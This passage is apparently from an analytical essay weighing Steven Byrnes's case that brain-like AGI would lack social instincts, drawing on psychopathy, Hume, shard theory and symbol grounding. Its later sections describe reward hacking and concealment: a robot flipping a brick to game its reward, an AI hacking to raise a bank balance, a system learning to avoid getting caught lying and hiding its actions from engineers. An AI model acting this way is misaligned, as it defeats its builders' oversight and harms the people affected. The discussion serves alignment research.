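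This leaves a gap in Byrnes's argument that no aspect of the social instincts is essential. He points to many people who each lack some of the typical drives, but this doesn't show that a person could do without all of them. An airliner, likewise, can keep flying after losing either of its two engines, but not after losing both. Perhaps a child needs some reason to find other people interesting, and any of several drives would provide one. No human case can rule this out, because no known person lacks all of the drives.

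How much this matters depends on which drives the asymmetry involves. Psychopathy provides fairly good evidence about compassion and guilt, because the affective part of the scale measures callousness and lack of remorse. It provides much poorer evidence about the wish for approval. Grandiosity is one of the defining traits of psychopathy, and a grandiose person may care about admiration more than most people do. Someone who wants admiration has a strong reason to learn what other people value and become good at it. The wish for approval is therefore one of the drives most likely to help a child become competent, but it is also the one these cases provide the least evidence about.

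### Learning from other people

People with psychopathy also grew up among people without it, who fed them, talked to them and sent them to school. Some researchers think that human intelligence is mostly skill at using this kind of help. If they are right, a mind that cared nothing for other people might never have become intelligent.

In the best-known experiment on this question, published in 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests measured physical skills, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work. Others measured social skills, such as copying a solution that someone had just shown them, following a person's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do. On the physical tests, the children and chimpanzees both succeeded about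 68 per cent of the time and the orangutans about 59 per cent. On the social tests, the children succeeded about 74 per cent of the time and the apes about half as often.

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that toddlers start with an advantage over apes in learning from and communicating with others, rather than being cleverer in every way, and that this advantage lets them learn everything else their culture has to teach. Humans ran all the tests, which weakens the comparison because the children dealt with their own species and the apes did not. The tests also measured skills such as following an adult's gaze, which a child can do without wishing the adult well.

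Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, thinks motives are involved. He attributes the child's advantage to shared intentionality, the capacity to share attention and intentions with someone else. *Social Neuro AI* (2021) summarises his ontogenetic adaptation hypothesis as the claim that infants' distinctive social skills are adaptations for life in a cultural group whose members coordinate, communicate and learn from one another. He thinks a chimpanzee can understand what another animal is trying to do but lacks the child's wish to do things together and to share experiences for the sake of sharing them. Premise 2 would be doubtful if children couldn't learn language without that wish.

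An interview published as *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (2021) comes close to claiming that social instincts are part of general intelligence. It points out that very young children anticipate what other people are about to do and spontaneously offer to help, well before they can talk. It argues that language is a tool for achieving joint goals, so an AI probably needs to understand joint goals to understand language. But an agent could understand what a joint goal is, and notice when people have one, without wanting to join in.

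In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that individual people are not especially good at working things out for themselves, and that human abilities come from knowledge built up over many generations. One of his examples is the expedition led by Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people, who lived there, made flour from a fern called nardoo. The explorers tried to do the same, but they left out some of the steps that make the plant safe to eat, and they starved while eating it. These steps are hard to discover by thinking, and even people who follow them may not know why they matter. Henrich says that natural selection has therefore made people eager to copy others, especially those who are successful or respected.

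The psychologist Cecilia Heyes agrees that culture matters this much but thinks far less of the equipment for it is innate. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) she argues that children learn to imitate and to understand other minds, much as they learn to read. Her short list of innate differences between humans and other apes includes more powerful general-purpose learning and a tendency to attend to faces and voices, which fits premise 1 well. But it also includes a friendlier temperament, which makes people tolerant of one another and company rewarding. If that is right, even a theory with very little innate content includes a social motive.

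According to the social intelligence hypothesis, as *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (2012) presents it, human brains evolved mainly to coordinate with other people, and reasoning and problem solving are by-products. This is a claim about how reasoning evolved. An ability can persist without the purpose it first served, so engineers don't have to repeat that evolutionary history to build a machine that can reason.

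### What an artificial learner could use instead

A child has to learn its culture from living people, who may be busy, bored or unwilling to teach. An artificial learner can get much of that culture from text, video and computer code supplied by its developers, as language models already do, so it doesn't have to please anyone to keep learning.

However, Byrnes warns against equating what language models do with human imitation. During a language model's main training, the learning algorithm turns observed text directly into a tendency to produce similar text, which he calls "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". He thinks nothing in biology works like this. A person who copies a neighbour's way of cooking a plant must have some motive to do it, and in his view all motives come from innate drives. Likewise, giving a brain-like AGI a library would not be enough unless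 something made it want to read and to use what it had read.

The motive to learn from people could be entirely selfish. An experienced AGI could seek out new information purely as a means to an end, and it could likewise learn from engineers because asking them is quicker than starting from scratch. People who care little for others often learn from them this way, and a con artist may study people more closely than a kind person does.

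A beginner can't reason this way, so an AGI may still need an innate bias toward faces and speech. But this bias needn't involve concern for anyone. A reward for attending to speech depends on whether the sound is speech, not on how the speaker feels. Even the friendly temperament on Heyes's list may be easy to replace. It keeps children close to the adults who teach them and stops everyone from fighting, but developers can control where a program runs without giving it such a temperament.

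Some AI researchers who call for social instincts mean little more than the ability to attend to other people and learn from them. *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2021) includes a social instinct among the few its proposed system would need, and says that not every human instinct has to be replicated. Its examples of social instinct are recognising faces, making eye contact, following someone's gaze and attending to caregivers, but not compassion or guilt. *Social Neuro AI* calls social interaction the "dark matter" of AI, but its practical proposal is that social learning in animals could inspire artificial agents that cooperate better with people and one another. Social learning would be useful even if intelligence were possible without it.

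Reser (2022), in *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery*, writes that strong AI, meaning AI with a mind comparable to a human one, would need a computer equivalent of the modules that govern social behaviour in mammals. This seems to contradict premise 2 more directly, but he appears to be discussing how to make such a system humane, and his explanation of how it would think doesn't depend on those modules. The system keeps a set of ideas active in working memory, replaces a few at a time, and uses the ones that remain to search for the next. None of this requires it to feel anything for anyone. If this reading is right, Reser agrees with Byrnes that a machine needs social instincts to be good to people, but gives no reason to think it needs them to be intelligent.

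### Inheriting a culture and inventing one

The objection from cultural learning has a harder version. One callous person can do well in a society that other people built and maintain, but a whole population of callous people might not have been able to build it. Byrnes says in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that if billions of humans could develop language, science and a world economy from nothing, then so could billions of brain-like AGIs. He adds that a group of AGIs working together and exchanging ideas would itself count as an AGI.

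This is a good reply to people who think that intelligence belongs to societies and not to individuals, but it is circular as a defence of premise 2. The billions of humans had social instincts. They taught their children, kept promises to strangers and wanted their neighbours to think well of them. Whether AGIs without any of these feelings could do the same depends on whether self-interest alone can hold a civilisation together, and no civilisation in history has had to rely on it. AGIs might manage this more easily than people would, because copies of the same program with the same goal would have good reason to share what they learned, whether or not they liked one another. But this is speculation, and the data on psychopathy aren't evidence for or against it.

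Premise 2 is easier to defend because human culture already exists, much of it in a form that a computer can read. An AGI that could learn from that culture and then do original work would be capable enough to raise the problem that worries Byrnes. Compassion and guilt therefore look unnecessary for building one, and the wish for approval probably is too, though there is less human evidence for that. Byrnes's cases don't support his broader claim that no aspect of the social instincts is essential. Some interest in people may well be necessary at the start of learning, but an AGI could have that interest and still not care whether the people it learned from lived or died.

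## Whether moral motives need innate drives

Premise 3 is that an AGI would stay indifferent to the people it learned from unless some innate drive made it care. Premise 4 is that its builders won't supply such a drive by default. Byrnes defends premise 3 with several arguments, some stronger than others.

### Where a chain of reasons ends

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation* (partly rewritten in June 2026), Byrnes considers a person on hunger strike for freedom. The striker will probably say that the wish to eat comes from the body and the wish for freedom comes from reason. Byrnes asks why the striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. Any answer the striker gives will be something else that freedom leads to, which raises the same question again. The questions stop only at something that simply feels good or bad, and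 Byrnes claims that this feeling has to come from an innate drive.

The last step needs more support than the rest, because a person may have learned a feeling even if they have no further reason for it, as people learn to love a particular football club. Byrnes relies on a theory of how things come to feel good to show that such feelings trace back to something innate.

The theory draws on temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of how good each situation is. When situation s leads to situation s′ and brings reward r, the learner calculates an error,

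δ = r + V(s′) − V(s),

and adjusts V(s) by that amount, or by some fraction of it. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets some cheese. If the cheese brings a reward of 1 and both values start at zero, the error is 1, so the sound gains value. Anything that regularly comes before the sound can then gain value from it. Byrnes thinks value spreads between thoughts in a similar way. If the idea of clearing an inbox always leads straight to the thought of one unpleasant email, clearing the inbox becomes unpleasant too, even when the email doesn't come to mind.

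If the reward r is always zero and every V starts at zero, δ is always zero, so there is no value to spread and no amount of experience will make anything matter to the learner. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and Atari games by planning with a model it had built itself. He says that if programmers fixed its reward at zero, it would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice.

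This is good evidence that a system like MuZero needs some reward, but premise 3 requires a social one. Someone who thinks the desire for justice develops from hunger, comfort and boredom can accept the algebra. Byrnes therefore needs other evidence, such as the small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, and people whose social drives seem weak.

De Font-Reaulx raises a different problem. If reward consists only of innate signals from things like food, sex and injury, then science and love look like mere means of getting more of those signals. Byrnes can answer by distinguishing drives from goals. Rewards shape what a person comes to want, but the person then wants freedom or a friend's recovery rather than more reward signals. Rewards could instead be the goals people acquire, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children do well, but de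 Font-Reaulx points out that people have to learn those goals, and this learning needs something to aim at before the goals exist.

De Font-Reaulx himself proposes that innate reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity the mind estimates, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. Reflection can correct these signals. For example, someone who wants a doughnut wants it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. Reasoning has a larger role here than in the equation above, but the evidence still comes from innate signals, and de Font-Reaulx says that a learner whose signals are systematically misleading won't arrive at the right values. An AGI whose rewards were unrelated to human welfare would be in at least as bad a position.

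### "Is", "ought" and the passions

Byrnes also appeals to the philosopher David Hume, who complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moralists move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* sums up the usual reading, often called Hume's law, as "No-Ought-From-Is". Byrnes applies this to the brain, saying that without the Steering Subsystem the cortex could only build a model that predicts its inputs, and that such a model contains only claims about what is.

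He admits that not everyone accepts Hume's law. Scholars also disagree about what Hume meant. Qu's *Laying Down Hume's Law* says that some read him as forbidding logical deductions from "is" to "ought", while others think he only raised difficulties that someone could overcome. Qu thinks Hume ruled out every form of inference from "is" to "ought".

The logician A. N. Prior also gave a well-known counterexample to Hume's law. His premise is that tea-drinking is common in England. It follows logically that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If that sentence is a moral claim, then a moral claim has followed from a fact. If it isn't, then it and another non-moral claim, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, together imply the moral claim that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Brown (2015), in *Two Versions of Hume's Law*, calls the counterexample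 ingenious and tries to reconcile it with the law.

Friedman objects on other grounds in *A Refutation of Hume's Law*. He starts from intuitionism, the view that people perceive moral facts imperfectly through a moral sense, as they perceive physical facts through sight. He argues that if certain facts turned out to be true, an "ought" could be derived from an "is", so logic alone can't establish Hume's law. He doesn't claim to have made such a derivation himself.

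This debate matters less to premise 3 than one might expect, because Hume's law concerns which statements follow from which, not what motivates people to act. Prior's puzzle doesn't give anyone a motive to act on its conclusion. An AGI could correctly deduce that it ought to keep a promise and then break it. If people do have a moral sense, an AGI might lack that too.

Byrnes needs another of Hume's claims, that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reason can work out how to get what a person wants, but the wanting comes from what Hume called the passions. The blog post *Deriving ought from is* (2009) explains how Hume might still allow a kind of "ought". In its account, a person ought to do something when they have a reason to, and reasons depend on desires. A professor who wants chocolate and knows there is some in the cupboard ought to go there, other things being equal. A woman who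 sympathises with a man on the rack ought to stop the torturer. Both conclusions follow from facts that include a desire. If the woman felt no sympathy, this argument would give her no reason to intervene.

### The rationalist reply

Moral rationalists, most famously Immanuel Kant, think Hume was wrong about this. They hold that morality consists of requirements of reason, so a fully rational agent would act on them regardless of what it wanted.

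In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argues that moral motives don't require a prior desire, by comparing morality with prudence. Someone who will need to speak Italian in six weeks has a reason to study it now, even if she feels no desire to. Seeing this can be enough to make her study. We can say that she now wants to learn Italian, but Nagel thinks this desire results from her reasoning and didn't have to exist beforehand. He argues that altruism works similarly. A person who fully recognizes that he is one among many equally real people can see that someone else's pain gives him a reason to help.

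If Nagel is right, a chain of "why?" questions can end with a person recognising a reason. Followers of Hume reply that prudence also depends on caring about one's future self, which some people hardly do. In *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), Christine Korsgaard answers this kind of reply by arguing that rage, grief or depression can stop people from acting on a reason they recognise, just as they can stop people from accepting a logical conclusion. Such cases show that people are sometimes irrational, which rationalists never denied.

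Korsgaard's answer is consistent, but it makes rationalism less reassuring to anyone building an AGI. If an agent can be very clever and still fail to be rational in her sense, making an AGI cleverer doesn't guarantee that it will act morally. Rationalists would have to show that skill at science and planning brings moral motivation. Byrnes sees no obvious sign of this in people. He contrasts Emmy Noether, a brilliant mathematician and by all appearances a good person, with William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later campaigned for eugenics. He accepts that any two such people differ in many other ways, and says even a reliable link between intelligence and morality in humans might not hold for minds far outside the human range.

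Byrnes takes no position on whether there are moral facts. If cruelty is wrong, an AGI might discover that and not care. It might also behave well to win allies, but Byrnes doesn't count that as a moral motive.

The experience of hunger strikers supports the rationalists. The cause doesn't feel like an urge to them, and they plan far more to serve it than to satisfy their hunger. They take vows and keep food out of reach, but hardly ever plan ways to make themselves give in. If hunger and the love of freedom both come from innate drives, this asymmetry needs an explanation. Byrnes suggests that people have to think about themselves to make such plans, and that they strongly associate these thoughts with how they would look to others. On his account, this triggers pride and other social instincts, which then favour the cause. This would explain why a drive can feel like reason, though the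 explanation depends on his wider theory of how people think about their own minds.

### Knowing the rules and not caring

Psychopaths are a useful test because many of them seem to understand morality. Byrnes says they can correctly answer quiz questions about what is honourable or just, but the answers don't motivate them. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, a 2010 study by Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser, supports him. It found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas in much the same way as healthy people did. Byrnes also cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, which describes attempts to teach psychopaths empathy that mainly made them better at faking it. Appeals to their interest in staying out of prison seem to work better.

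Some researchers doubt that psychopaths understand the rules as well as this suggests. In 1995, James Blair found that a small group of psychopaths didn't distinguish between moral rules, such as the one against hitting people, and conventions, such as those about clothing. But in a 2012 study of 109 prisoners by Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl, overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners made the distinction, although some of the component traits did.

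In *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols argued that if moral motives come from reason, people who lack them should reason badly, and psychopaths don't seem to. Heidi Maibom replied in 2005 that psychopaths do reason badly about practical matters. For example, they abandon plans and repeat choices that have already seriously harmed them. This describes impulsive psychopaths well, but the research on intelligence suggests that a person can be callous without being impulsive.

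Jeanette Kennett made a different reply in 2002. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others feel but are scrupulous about fairness and duty. She concluded that respect for reasons matters more than empathy to being a moral agent. Her argument would count against premise 3 only if autistic people had no social drives, and the evidence suggests they do. In two studies in the late 1990s, Blair and colleagues showed people pictures of others in distress and measured how much the viewers' skin sweated. Psychopathic offenders reacted less than other prisoners, while autistic children reacted about as much as other children. These results are roughly what one would expect if caring depends on an automatic reaction to distress and not on skill at working out what people feel.

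A rationalist can still say that a callous person is making a mistake, so none of this refutes rationalism. But the mistake seems to leave most of the person's abilities intact, which is enough reason to worry that an AGI could also be both capable and indifferent.

### Care in other animals

Hume treated sympathy as a basic fact about human nature. Biologists and neuroscientists have since asked where it came from.

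In *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), the primatologist Frans de Waal argues against what he calls veneer theory, the idea that morality is a thin cultural coating over a selfish animal. Chimpanzees console the losers of fights. In a 2003 experiment by Sarah Brosnan and de Waal, capuchin monkeys that had been content to trade tokens for cucumber often refused it after seeing another monkey get a grape. De Waal sees such reactions as building blocks of morality. He doesn't think monkeys are moral, because he suspects that only humans reason impartially about how everyone should behave. The capuchin experiment is weak evidence about compassion, because the monkey is objecting to its own worse reward.

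In *Braintrust* (2011), the philosopher Patricia Churchland argues that morality begins with parental care. In her account, mammals evolved to extend their care for themselves to their helpless young, and in some species to mates, relatives and friends. The hormones oxytocin and vasopressin play a part in this. She argues that social animals then work out moral rules when they care about one another and have to live together.

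De Waal and Churchland both support the general form of premise 3, that reasoning about right and wrong works on existing feelings. But Churchland is sceptical of theories that give each kind of moral concern its own innate foundation. If attachment and general learning are enough to produce these concerns, the brain may not contain separate drives for fairness or loyalty, and a builder would have less circuitry to understand.

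### Raising a kind machine

Most people would probably say that the way to make a machine kind is to bring it up well. *Position Paper* (2025) argues that an AGI will need to acquire a personal code of ethics, and that we can't expect everyone to find its values acceptable, just as we can't with a human's. If an AGI has to acquire its values, perhaps it could get them from a loving family.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) against the idea that a loving upbringing would be enough to make an AI kind. He compared parental love to a lever on a wall, which does nothing if someone takes it home without the machinery behind the wall. Loving parents help to make children kind because human genes build a brain that responds to love in that way, and the machinery behind that response may be far more complicated than the love itself.

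Hand-reared animals show what happens when an animal without a human brain gets a roughly human upbringing. In the 1930s, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua learned to follow many instructions but never to speak. Travis, a chimpanzee who had lived in a Connecticut home since infancy, mauled his owner's friend in 2009. Researchers in Budapest raised wolf pups by hand and compared them with dogs. When an experimenter blocked access to some food, the dogs soon looked back at the person with them, while the wolves mostly kept trying. At four months, the dog puppies showed attachment to their carers and the wolves didn't. But in 2022 a Swedish team found signs of attachment in slightly older wolves, so this difference may be one of degree.

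However, wolves and chimpanzees have social instincts of their own, so these cases show only that human parenting can't replace one species' instincts with another's. Byrnes needs the stronger claim that parenting can't produce moral motives in a creature with no social instincts. For that case, he suggests trying to raise a rock, but a rock can't learn anything. The most informative test would be a very capable learner with devoted parents and no social drives, but no such learner is known.

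In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), David Jilk and colleagues proposed reverse-engineering the human social instincts and installing them in the AGI before raising it in a loving family. Byrnes agrees with this order and thinks the family would probably work, but he doubts that it is practical. Computer chips operate about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running calculations in parallel, an AGI could get through 20 years of experience in about a week. Thousands of hours of conversation with people would then take up nearly all the training time, and a company that skipped them would get ahead. Byrnes wonders whether an AGI could instead learn mostly by watching people, perhaps in speeded-up videos.

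### After childhood

A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its developers deployed it, and Byrnes thinks this would weaken the effects of even a good upbringing.

*Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* compares two accounts of how people develop. In one, children learn certain patterns of thought and behaviour and keep them for life. In the other, people keep adjusting throughout life to whatever best suits their own reward function in their current surroundings. On this second account, someone may learn one way of behaving around parents, another around friends, and a third as an adult in a distant city.

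Byrnes thinks the second account is mostly right. He takes twin and adoption studies to suggest that, abuse and neglect aside, the effects of parenting style fade as children grow up. Whole societies also change their minds, as Americans did about same-sex marriage. He accepts that some things persist into adulthood, such as regional accents and certain phobias.

He also doubts that parents control what a child finds rewarding, even at home. They can praise a child a few times a day, without knowing what the child is thinking, and the child may not enjoy the praise. A child who enjoys defiance might have 3,000 rewarding thoughts a day, and each reward reinforces the exact thought that produced it.

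The genetic evidence is less clear. In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues studied seven-year-old British twins and attributed about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest to genes, and almost none of it to the home the twins shared. But genes can act indirectly. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that a child who inherits a small, weak body has better reasons to learn to be afraid. In a 2016 adoption study by Luke Hyde and colleagues, toddlers whose birth mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour tended to be more callous, but plenty of praise and encouragement from an adoptive mother reduced this inherited risk.

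Severe neglect is stronger evidence that childhood matters. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children from Romanian institutions to foster care or usual care, which generally meant staying in the institution. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported in 2015 that, at about age 12, children who had lived in institutions had more callous and unemotional traits than children who never had. Among boys, those assigned to foster care had fewer of these traits than those assigned to usual care. There is no reason to think the two groups began with different instincts, so instincts evidently need a tolerable childhood to develop normally.

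Byrnes accepts that his picture of childhood influences fading is oversimplified, and that it might be wrong in ways that matter for an AGI. An AGI could do something irreversible soon after leaving its developers' care, or edit its own code and so lock in whatever goals it had at the time. Its childhood could also be much stranger than any human's. One commenter adds that even if a learner could in principle adopt any values, it might need more than a lifetime to reach some of them.

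So upbringing matters, and it might matter even more for a machine. The Romanian studies show that a lack of care can damage a disposition most children have, but they are not evidence that care could produce it in a learner that started without it.

### Shard theory

In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner start from much the same picture of the brain as Byrnes but are more hopeful. Suppose a baby tastes juice and gets a reward. The reward strengthens whatever the brain was computing just before, so the baby becomes more likely to reach for juice when it next sees some. As the child learns more about the world, the same cluster of computations can begin to produce plans for getting juice from a cupboard or a shop.

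Pope and Turner call such a cluster a shard. They think human values consist of many shards, each active in situations like the ones that formed it. This could explain why someone would wade into a pond to save a drowning child but give very little money to save one abroad.

On this theory, the genome's contribution can be fairly crude, because people learn most of their moral motivation. If simple rewards and an ordinary life are enough to produce people who care about one another, perhaps simple rewards and the right training would be enough for an AGI, and its builders wouldn't need to understand the hypothalamus in detail.

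Byrnes accepts that values are learned and that a learner doesn't have to aim at reward, but he thinks the reward function has an outsized influence on which goals a person ends up with. The juice example works because we already know that sugar is rewarding. It is much less obvious which reward would produce a shard that cares about a stranger's pain. Praise alone doesn't explain it, because something has to make praise rewarding. A child who wanted only food and warmth could learn to please the people who provided them, but might stop once those people no longer did. If empathy arises without any special circuits, as some researchers think, the reward needed to produce such a shard could be simple.

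People's values also differ partly for genetic reasons, which seems to count against any theory that says values are learned. Byrnes answers that people inherit somewhat different reward functions and then learn different things from them. This defends shard theory's account of learning but undermines its more hopeful conclusion, because it means that differences in rewards do affect what people come to value.

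Even if the necessary rule is simple enough to write in a few lines of code, researchers might take decades to find it.

### What builders would write instead

Builders of a brain-like AGI can't leave its reward function empty, because it would then act at random, just as MuZero would make random moves without a reward. Byrnes expects them to write into it whatever they want the machine to achieve.

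The company that rewards its AI for a growing bank balance starts with a version that can do little beyond what the owners had in mind, such as adjusting prices and writing better advertisements. The balance goes up, and the owners conclude that they chose a good reward. But all their evidence comes from a system that made money honestly because it couldn't do anything else. A more competent version could borrow or hack its way to a higher balance, and the same rule would reward that too, because it rewards any increase.

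This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes says there is no principled difference between a loophole and a clever solution the designer hadn't thought of. Engineers use reinforcement learning because they want clever solutions, so they get loopholes too. In a 2017 DeepMind experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for how high the underside of the red brick was. The robot turned the red brick upside down, which raised its underside without stacking it.

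That mistake was easy to notice and fix. The bank's owners could likewise try adding a penalty for borrowing or for lying. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a February 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that the learning process turns harmless-sounding aims into ruthless ones. A penalty for lying becomes a penalty for getting caught lying. A reward for making someone happy could lead the system to drug them. Engineers can correct mistakes only while they can see them and the system can't stop them from acting. A sufficiently competent system could hide what it was doing until it was too late.

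Builders might try to avoid this by giving an AGI no preferences about the future. Byrnes thinks such an AGI would get very little done, and that a less cautious company would soon replace it with one that had such preferences.

Byrnes makes an exception for AI that gets its abilities by imitating people, which he says isn't ruthless by default because most of the people it imitates aren't. But he thinks imitation alone can't take an AI far beyond what humans already know, and that developers will eventually add a powerful search for whatever gets results. One commenter on the essay objects that a system built on human imitation might keep human-like goals while it became better at achieving them. In reply, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make scientific progress, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to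 keep. He thinks this selection would have to favour whatever got results, and that over the centuries it would dilute what the models had learned from people. No experiment has come close to testing this.

Premise 4 can be true even if builders want an AGI that treats people well. Companies have good commercial reasons to want one, and many of their engineers would want it anyway, but they would have to write code that produces it. If they rewarded the AGI whenever someone pressed a button marked "kind", a capable AGI might learn to want the button pressed. Premise 4 is therefore most convincing if premise 5 is also true. Builders who knew how to write a reward that made an AGI care about people could choose whether to include it, which they can't do at present, though they might still leave it out to save money or time.

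## Why circuits fixed by the genome cannot easily refer to learned concepts

If Byrnes is right about where motives come from, the hypothalamus and brainstem must contain rules that respond to other people's feelings and opinions. The genome specifies these rules. Some of them change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty, but they are not learned from experience. It is hard to see how they could respond to concepts that don't exist until a person has learned them. This difficulty is the main theoretical reason for premise 6, that the social instincts are hard to work out.

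### Sugar and human flourishing

A reward for sugar is easy to build. Receptors on the tongue respond to sweet things, and nerve fibres carry their signals to a part of the brainstem that handles taste. These fibres run to much the same place in everyone, so the genome can specify a connection from there to the circuits that produce reward. This connection doesn't require any concept of sugar, and it also rewards other sweet substances, such as saccharin.

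A reward for human flourishing is harder for the genome to specify, because no receptor responds to flourishing. To judge whether someone is flourishing, a person has to know about health, friendship and work, and may have to learn how they are doing from a letter. All of that knowledge is in the cortex, so an innate circuit that rewarded flourishing would have to get its input from there.

Circuits fixed by the genome cannot easily refer to the cortex's concepts because those concepts have no labels. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines the contents of the cortex as a vast number of entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". An observer could not tell from such an entry whether it concerns friendship or the weather.

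Artificial neural networks have the same property. If a programmer swaps two units in the same layer of an ordinary network, along with all their connections, the network still computes the same thing, but each unit now does what the other did. Two networks that start from different random values can therefore learn the same things and store them in different places. A wire attached to unit 12 before training would carry different information in each network.

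Let x be the pattern of activity in a person's cortex, and let C be the set of patterns that occur when they believe someone has insulted them. The brain needs an innate reaction that occurs when x is in C and mostly doesn't occur otherwise. But the genome has to specify the reaction, or some procedure for connecting it to C, before C exists, and C is different in every brain. This is called the symbol grounding problem, though the philosopher Stevan Harnad used that name in 1990 for the broader question of how symbols in a computer can mean anything at all. Byrnes assumes that patterns in the cortex represent things in the world, and asks how the hypothalamus can distinguish which pattern represents what.

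### An insult

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, who says something about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. To be hurt by this, he has to understand her sentence, remember what he knows about her and work out what she left unsaid. Some pattern of firing in his cortex represents the result. Byrnes thinks the hurt comes from an innate drive to feel liked or admired, so this pattern has to affect a particular circuit in his hypothalamus or brainstem.

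The genome could not have wired those neurons to that circuit, because they came to represent Rita's opinion only after he had met her and learned English, and his DNA could not have specified beforehand which neurons those would be.

Another answer is that the brain learns the connection, which requires a teaching signal that at least sometimes indicates that an insult has just occurred. If the signal comes from the Steering Subsystem, then the Steering Subsystem can already detect insults, which is what we were trying to explain. If it comes from the cortex, we have the same problem of explaining how one unlabelled pattern became the teaching signal for this drive. A satisfactory answer has to identify a signal that the brainstem can calculate without understanding insults, but that accompanies them often enough for the brain to learn from it.

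Byrnes gives several reasons to doubt that people learn to dislike insults the way they learn to like money. Such learning would remove the puzzle, because a child might notice that disapproval leads to punishment and lost treats, and the innate rules would then only need to refer to pain and food. His first reason is that children want respect from a remarkably young age, even when nothing else seems to depend on it. He would also be happier to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do far more for him. Finally, the desire for respect seems to exist in every culture, yet its strength varies from person to person, as sensitivity to pain does. He would expect less variation in a useful learned habit, such as scratching an itch with one's fingernails.

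None of these is decisive. Someone who has learned that famous admirers are usually useful might enjoy Tom Hanks's good opinion out of habit, and people also vary in many learned tastes. The early age at which children want respect is better evidence, though Byrnes relies on what he thinks parents will recognise and doesn't cite a study. An innate wish for approval is plausible, and if it exists, the brain must have some way to solve the grounding problem.

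### Short-term predictors

Byrnes thinks much of the solution lies in small learning devices that he calls short-term predictors. Each receives two kinds of input. The context is a large sample of the activity in the cortex, and the supervisor is a teaching signal from the Steering Subsystem that indicates whether a particular innate reaction, such as a cringe, is happening. The predictor's output, a prediction of that reaction, goes back to the Steering Subsystem.

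In the simplest textbook version, the context is a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ, and the predictor multiplies each by an adjustable weight:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If the supervisor then reports a value y, each weight changes by

η(y − prediction)xᵢ,

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. When the reaction is stronger than the prediction, this raises the weights on whatever was active in the cortex at the time. Neurons may use a more complicated rule, but Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on the details.

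Suppose a brainstem circuit detects skittering movements and makes a person jittery. (Some psychologists think people innately tend to notice spiders rather than fear them, which would make the fear easier to learn.) When a spider sets off this circuit, the cortex is representing the look of the spider, the word "spider", and perhaps a cobweb or the corner of a basement, and the predictor raises the weights on all of them. Later a friend says there is a spider behind the person's chair. The brainstem circuit has detected no skittering, but the predictor's output rises, and the Steering Subsystem can use this prediction to produce the jitters anyway. Byrnes calls this "defer-to-predictor mode".

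The predictor's inputs are unlabelled, like everything else in the cortex. But the genome determines which reaction trains the predictor and where its output goes, so the output always means that the jitters are expected. The Steering Subsystem can use this output without having a concept of a spider.

A teaching signal indicates when something happened but not what it was. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, a simple predictor will learn to predict jitters when the person thinks about her. Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider first, and by slowing the predictor's learning when attention is elsewhere.

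In principle, people could act as the supervisor for an AGI by providing the teaching signal for a predictor of human flourishing. Byrnes once suggested, in reply to a reader, that people could label YouTube videos second by second for good examples of flourishing. The labels would train the predictor, and the AGI would get a reward whenever its thoughts raised the predictor's output. He called this a lousy method but said it had a more than zero chance of working after much more thought. However, the predictor might learn to respond to something that merely goes with flourishing in videos, such as smiling faces or cheerful music.

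### How a gosling learns its mother

In filial imprinting, newly hatched geese become attached to something they see in their first day and follow it around. It is almost always their mother, but goslings that have lost her have followed other animals, and even boots and boxes. Byrnes uses imprinting as an exercise in solving the grounding problem, and warns that he hasn't read deeply about geese. His account has five steps.

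1. The gosling hatches with an untrained short-term predictor whose context is mostly visual. It also has a crude detector in the optic tectum, the bird's version of the superior colliculus, that responds to anything vaguely like a mother.
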